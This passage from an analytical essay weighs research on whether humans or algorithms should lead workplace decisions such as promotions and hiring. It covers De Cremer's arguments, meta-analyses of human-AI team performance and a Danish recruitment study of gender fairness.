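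The result of the decision matters too. *Artificial fairness?*, a study of police decisions, found no overall difference in perceived fairness between humans and algorithms, but people thought decisions were less biased when the outcome was good. The performance report in Chun and colleagues' third study contained no good or bad news, so participants could judge only the arrangement. The lack of bad news may favour the human, if Choi and Chao are right that people look for an impartial judge mainly after they lose.

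In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who let out holiday homes, then asked 223 participants about a city's system for detecting illegal lets. Participants considered a human working with an AI more able and more benevolent than an AI alone. Perceived fairness depended on perceived ability and integrity, while perceived benevolence had no clear additional effect. People may therefore want a human involved more to catch mistakes than to be kind, which complicates the explanation based on respect. Whether the AI followed fixed rules or calculated probabilities made no clear difference.

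*Is It Fair to be Accurate?* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on hiring and dismissal in which a company chose either a gender-biased algorithm or an unbiased but less accurate one. The choice affected observers' moral emotions, such as condemnation or praise, which in turn affected whether they would speak well or badly of the company. Approval of the unbiased algorithm depended on how much less accurate it was. Bansak and Paulson's respondents may have given bias little weight because no company in their survey had knowingly chosen the biased option.

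## Does it follow that humans should lead?

The 2022 experiments measured how fair people thought a joint decision was and which arrangement they preferred. De Cremer needs a reason why that preference should count before he can conclude that humans should lead. His writings contain three: people cooperate with decisions that a human leads, ethical decisions belong to humans, and people working with AI get better results than AI by itself. A company could accept one and reject the others, and they don't all support the same division of work.

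### Decisions that people will accept

In *AI Should Augment Human Intelligence, Not Replace It* (2021), written with the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov, De Cremer warns that people may distrust a machine in their team as they distrust other outsiders. They may share less information with it and avoid working with it. If staff at Anna's company resent the algorithm that scores them and stop logging their projects, its scores will become less accurate, however good the model was at the start.

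That is a good reason to introduce an algorithm slowly and to keep a person involved while staff are wary. But people can be mistaken about what the person adds. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants rated how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average was 75, and over 30% chose 100. Yet the human monitors in that experiment made the predictions slightly worse. Participants got no feedback on accuracy, so they could hardly have known this, though some might have wanted the oversight anyway.

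A preference for humans can also protect a biased manager. If the 40 men and 20 women in the invented company chose as Claudy and colleagues' participants did when they knew whom the human favoured, a manager who favoured men would get about 29 of the 60 votes. Acceptance by almost half the staff would not justify keeping him.

### Decisions that need a conscience

In *How AI tools can—and cannot—help organizations become more ethical*, De Cremer and Narayanan (2023) base their moral argument on what an ethical decision involves, not on what people prefer. They argue that following rules or optimising outcomes isn't enough, because companies keep facing situations that no rule anticipated. The decision-maker needs moral agency, a firm intention to act well even in unfamiliar situations, and the ability to take responsibility for the result.

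They argue that AI systems have none of these. A model finds patterns in data without understanding what its task means to the people it affects, and has no mental states that could amount to caring about them. More data, more computing power or a future technical breakthrough would not change this, because intention, care and responsibility are "deeply human attributes". When a system's output does good or harm, the moral judgement falls on the people who chose to use it.

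De Cremer and Narayanan therefore describe AI as a mirror. A model that learns from a company's past promotions will reproduce any prejudice in them, so complaining about its bias is like complaining about one's reflection. The analysts at Anna's company could still learn from the model by changing "woman" to "man" in a file and seeing whether the score changes, or by looking for patterns across thousands of decisions that no manager could spot in a single case. De Cremer and Narayanan conclude that humans should keep making ethical decisions and use AI to correct themselves. They call this "AI-in-the-loop", and would limit AI strictly to providing information about biases and moral flaws in the possible outcomes.

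An algorithm that only reports on bias has no share of the decision, whereas De Cremer and McGuire's participants seemed happy to give an algorithm about 40%. The moral argument, if it works, supports human control of ethical decisions, but it gives little support to a partnership in which the human merely has the larger share.

The argument also needs a line between ethical decisions and other decisions, which De Cremer has not drawn consistently. Firing someone is clearly an ethical decision, yet in the 2021 article he and Kasparov mention Amazon's use of algorithms to supervise workers "and even fire them" as an example of AI in the repetitive, rule-bound settings that suit it.

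It also doesn't follow that humans should make the decisions because they are responsible for them, since people are responsible for what they delegate. An airline is responsible for a landing that the autopilot flew, and a head of personnel can be responsible for a scoring system that she chose, tested and can switch off, without judging every candidate herself. De Cremer and Narayanan want managers to stop saying "the algorithm did it", which makes sense only if managers can be responsible for a decision that the algorithm made. But responsibility does require enough control to find out what the system is doing and to stop it.

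They could reply that someone about to lose her job deserves the judgement of a person who can understand what that means. The findings on respect suggest that many employees would agree. This argument is more about decency than accuracy, and it is probably the best part of the moral case.

 

But it covers only some decisions, and a manager who signs a list without reading it does nothing to meet the obligation.

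The argument also counts against humans, because De Cremer and Narayanan write that people currently lack the ethical maturity to ensure that AI does good. They point to a long record of corporate scandals and unconscious bias. Their remedy is "ethical upskilling", training in which managers study their own failings using AI as a mirror, but they report no trial of it. Until such training works, a company has to choose between a system without moral agency and a manager who has it but may use it badly. Anna could reasonably care more about getting a fair result than about whether the decision-maker has moral agency.

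One of their premises is now out of date. They wrote that machine learning reveals nothing that its data did not already contain, and concluded that it can't cope with new moral situations. Later that year, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) described FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with a program that checks its suggestions. FunSearch worked on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points that fit in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points. The largest set known before had 496, so the answer was not in the data. A computer can check an answer in mathematics but not in ethics, so this result doesn't show that AI can judge a new moral case well, but it does remove the general reason for thinking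 that it can't. The argument therefore has to rest on intention, care and responsibility, which concern what a decision-maker is rather than how good its decisions are.

### Decisions that turn out better

De Cremer and Kasparov base their case for augmentation on quality. They describe AI as fast, accurate and consistent, and people as better at imagining, anticipating and judging changing situations, and conclude that the two should do best together. Their evidence is a 2005 online chess tournament, which two amateurs with three computers won against teams that included grandmasters with computers, because the amateurs coordinated their machines better. De Cremer and Kasparov infer that the process of working together matters more than the strength of either partner, and that a human has to manage it.

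The tournament shows that a good process can beat a bad one, but not that adding a person to a strong machine usually helps. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI older than today's chatbots. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, though they did better than people alone, by 0.64. On tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do in hiring, that shortfall was 0.27.

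The results behind the average differed depending on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, people alone identified 81% of bird images correctly and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, the AI alone scored 73% and people 55%, and together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

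This bears directly on De Cremer's advice, because in more than 95% of the systems studied, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The results therefore show what tends to happen when humans have the last word, but provide almost no evidence about teams in which the AI does. The comparison is also demanding, since a company rarely knows in advance whether its staff or its software would do better alone.

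Newer AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) used AI agents to collect experiments on generative AI, which produces text or images, and found 420 suitable papers by October 2026. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, or 0.20 worse without the outliers. The analysis included only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models were probably well behind the best available in 2026.

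*Putting a human in the loop* helps explain the losses. In autumn 2021, 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American pupils had ranked in a maths test, with help from a simple statistical model or another person's estimates. The predictions missed the true rank by an average of 17.4 percentile points when participants could not adjust the recommendations, and by 18.0 when they could. The difference is small. But a human check is supposed to catch the worst recommendations, and participants adjusted these slightly less often than the others (60% against 64%), and by less when they did.

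These monitors weren't experts and had no information that the model lacked, but expertise may not be enough. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of schoolwork with an obviously wrong mark of 5 out of 10, and told them that either a colleague or an AI had given it. When the work deserved 8, teachers' corrected marks were still about 1.4 points off if they were told a colleague had given the 5, and the AI label added another 0.3. When the work deserved 2, the label made no clear difference. Teachers were thus more willing to let an unduly harsh mark stand if they were told it came from an AI, which is a concern for anyone an algorithm has wrongly turned down.

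Results were better in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where 23 expert quiz players teamed up with 16 AI agents over 24 matches and the teams beat both the people and the AI alone. The players missed a correct AI suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities and followed a misleading one in 1.7%. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025) directly compared ways of leading, with 486 people developing ideas. A language model that rewrote people's ideas improved quality substantially but made the ideas more alike and left people feeling less ownership. When the model only asked questions or made suggestions, quality also rose, without those drawbacks. This supports human leadership in creative work, but a promotion decision is a different kind of task.

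Accommodating people's preferences need not lower performance much either. In *Human–AI collaboration*, 287 people played a game in which they and an AI agent caught moving targets for a shared score. The agents followed hand-written rules. One always went for the best targets, even those the person was already chasing, and people chose it in only 22% of comparisons. Another left the person's targets alone, and people chose it 64% of the time. Team scores with these two agents were very close. In a second experiment, with 93 people and a bonus for high team scores, people chose the agent that left their targets alone 74% of the time. But neither player could overrule the other, so the game shows the value of an AI that stays out of people's way, not of putting people in charge.

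### A test on real recruitment

Studies can measure fairness as well as accuracy. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) measured statistical fairness at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of CVs and contact suitable people. Since 2023, a recommender system has first shown recruiters 100 candidates, whom they can consider or skip. The study covers 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which available women were chosen by the rate for men, so 1 means equal treatment.

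| Who chose the candidates | Jobs | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender's top picks, all jobs | 58,765 | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 21,695 | 0.81 |
| Recommender's top picks, jobs where recruiters checked them | 37,070 | 0.71 |
| Recruiters who checked the recommendations, then searched | 37,070 | 0.85 |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most convincing, because both rows cover the same jobs. Automatically contacting the recommender's top picks would have given a ratio of 0.71, while the recruiters reached 0.85 even though the company hid candidates' names, photos and gender from them.

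Kaya and Bogers also conclude that recruiters and AI together are fairer than recruiters alone, but this is less certain because recruiters chose when to skip the recommendations, partly according to the industry and how hard the job seemed. The recommender's own ratio was higher on the jobs where they checked its recommendations than on all jobs, which implies a ratio of roughly 0.68 on the jobs they skipped. Those jobs may have leaned further towards men from the start, which could account for much of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85.

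The case also complicates the image of the algorithm as a mirror. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recommender may have learned its bias from a period when recruiters could still see names and photos, and nobody retrained it during the study. If they are right, it reflected how recruiters used to decide, and the current recruiters had improved. If the company had corrected the recommender for this, it might have done as well as they did.

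### Dividing the work

On this evidence, whether humans should lead depends on who is better at the particular task, which a company can test. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they have, and recommends randomised trials of people alone, AI alone and both together. Where the AI is clearly better and the outcome is easy to check, as in detecting fake reviews, routine human approval will probably add errors. Promotion decisions are harder to check, because a company never learns how the people it rejected would have done. For these, humans have to decide at least what counts as merit, including whether seven months as a stand-in should matter.

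Splitting a task between people and AI may work better than having both judge all of it. In *AutoAnalysis*, human–AI combinations did better when each handled different parts, although the comparison was exploratory and the experiments differed in other ways. It may also help to let the AI decide which cases need a person. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025), a review, reports that collaboration seems to work best when AI delegates to humans, because people often misjudge their own abilities. An algorithm could settle the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a manager with full authority over them, so each would lead in a different sense.

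The manager needs real authority to override the algorithm, and the company needs to know whether she uses it well. She could record a reason for each override, so that analysts can later compare her changes with the original scores for accuracy and for their effect on men and women. Given how the Greek teachers behaved, rejections deserve more scrutiny than approvals. She could also write down her own view before she sees the score, since the teachers stayed close to the mark in front of them.

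Anna's manager can improve on the algorithm only if she has information it lacks. The participants in Zurich had the same nine facts about each pupil as the model, and their changes did more harm than good. Anna's manager knows about the seven months, but for candidates she has never worked with, she would need a statement from the candidate or a colleague. Without one, she would be guessing from the same file the algorithm used.

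The manager also needs time. At Jobindex, the ratio rose from 0.73 among candidates whom recruiters only saw in the list to 0.78 among those whose details they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention made the difference, although they didn't measure it directly. A manager with 60 files and a four-hour afternoon has four minutes for each. If she reviews only the ten candidates nearest the threshold, she has 24 minutes for each, but she would miss Anna if the unlogged months had pushed her score far below it. The company should add anyone who reports a gap in the record to the manager's review and give her a second afternoon.
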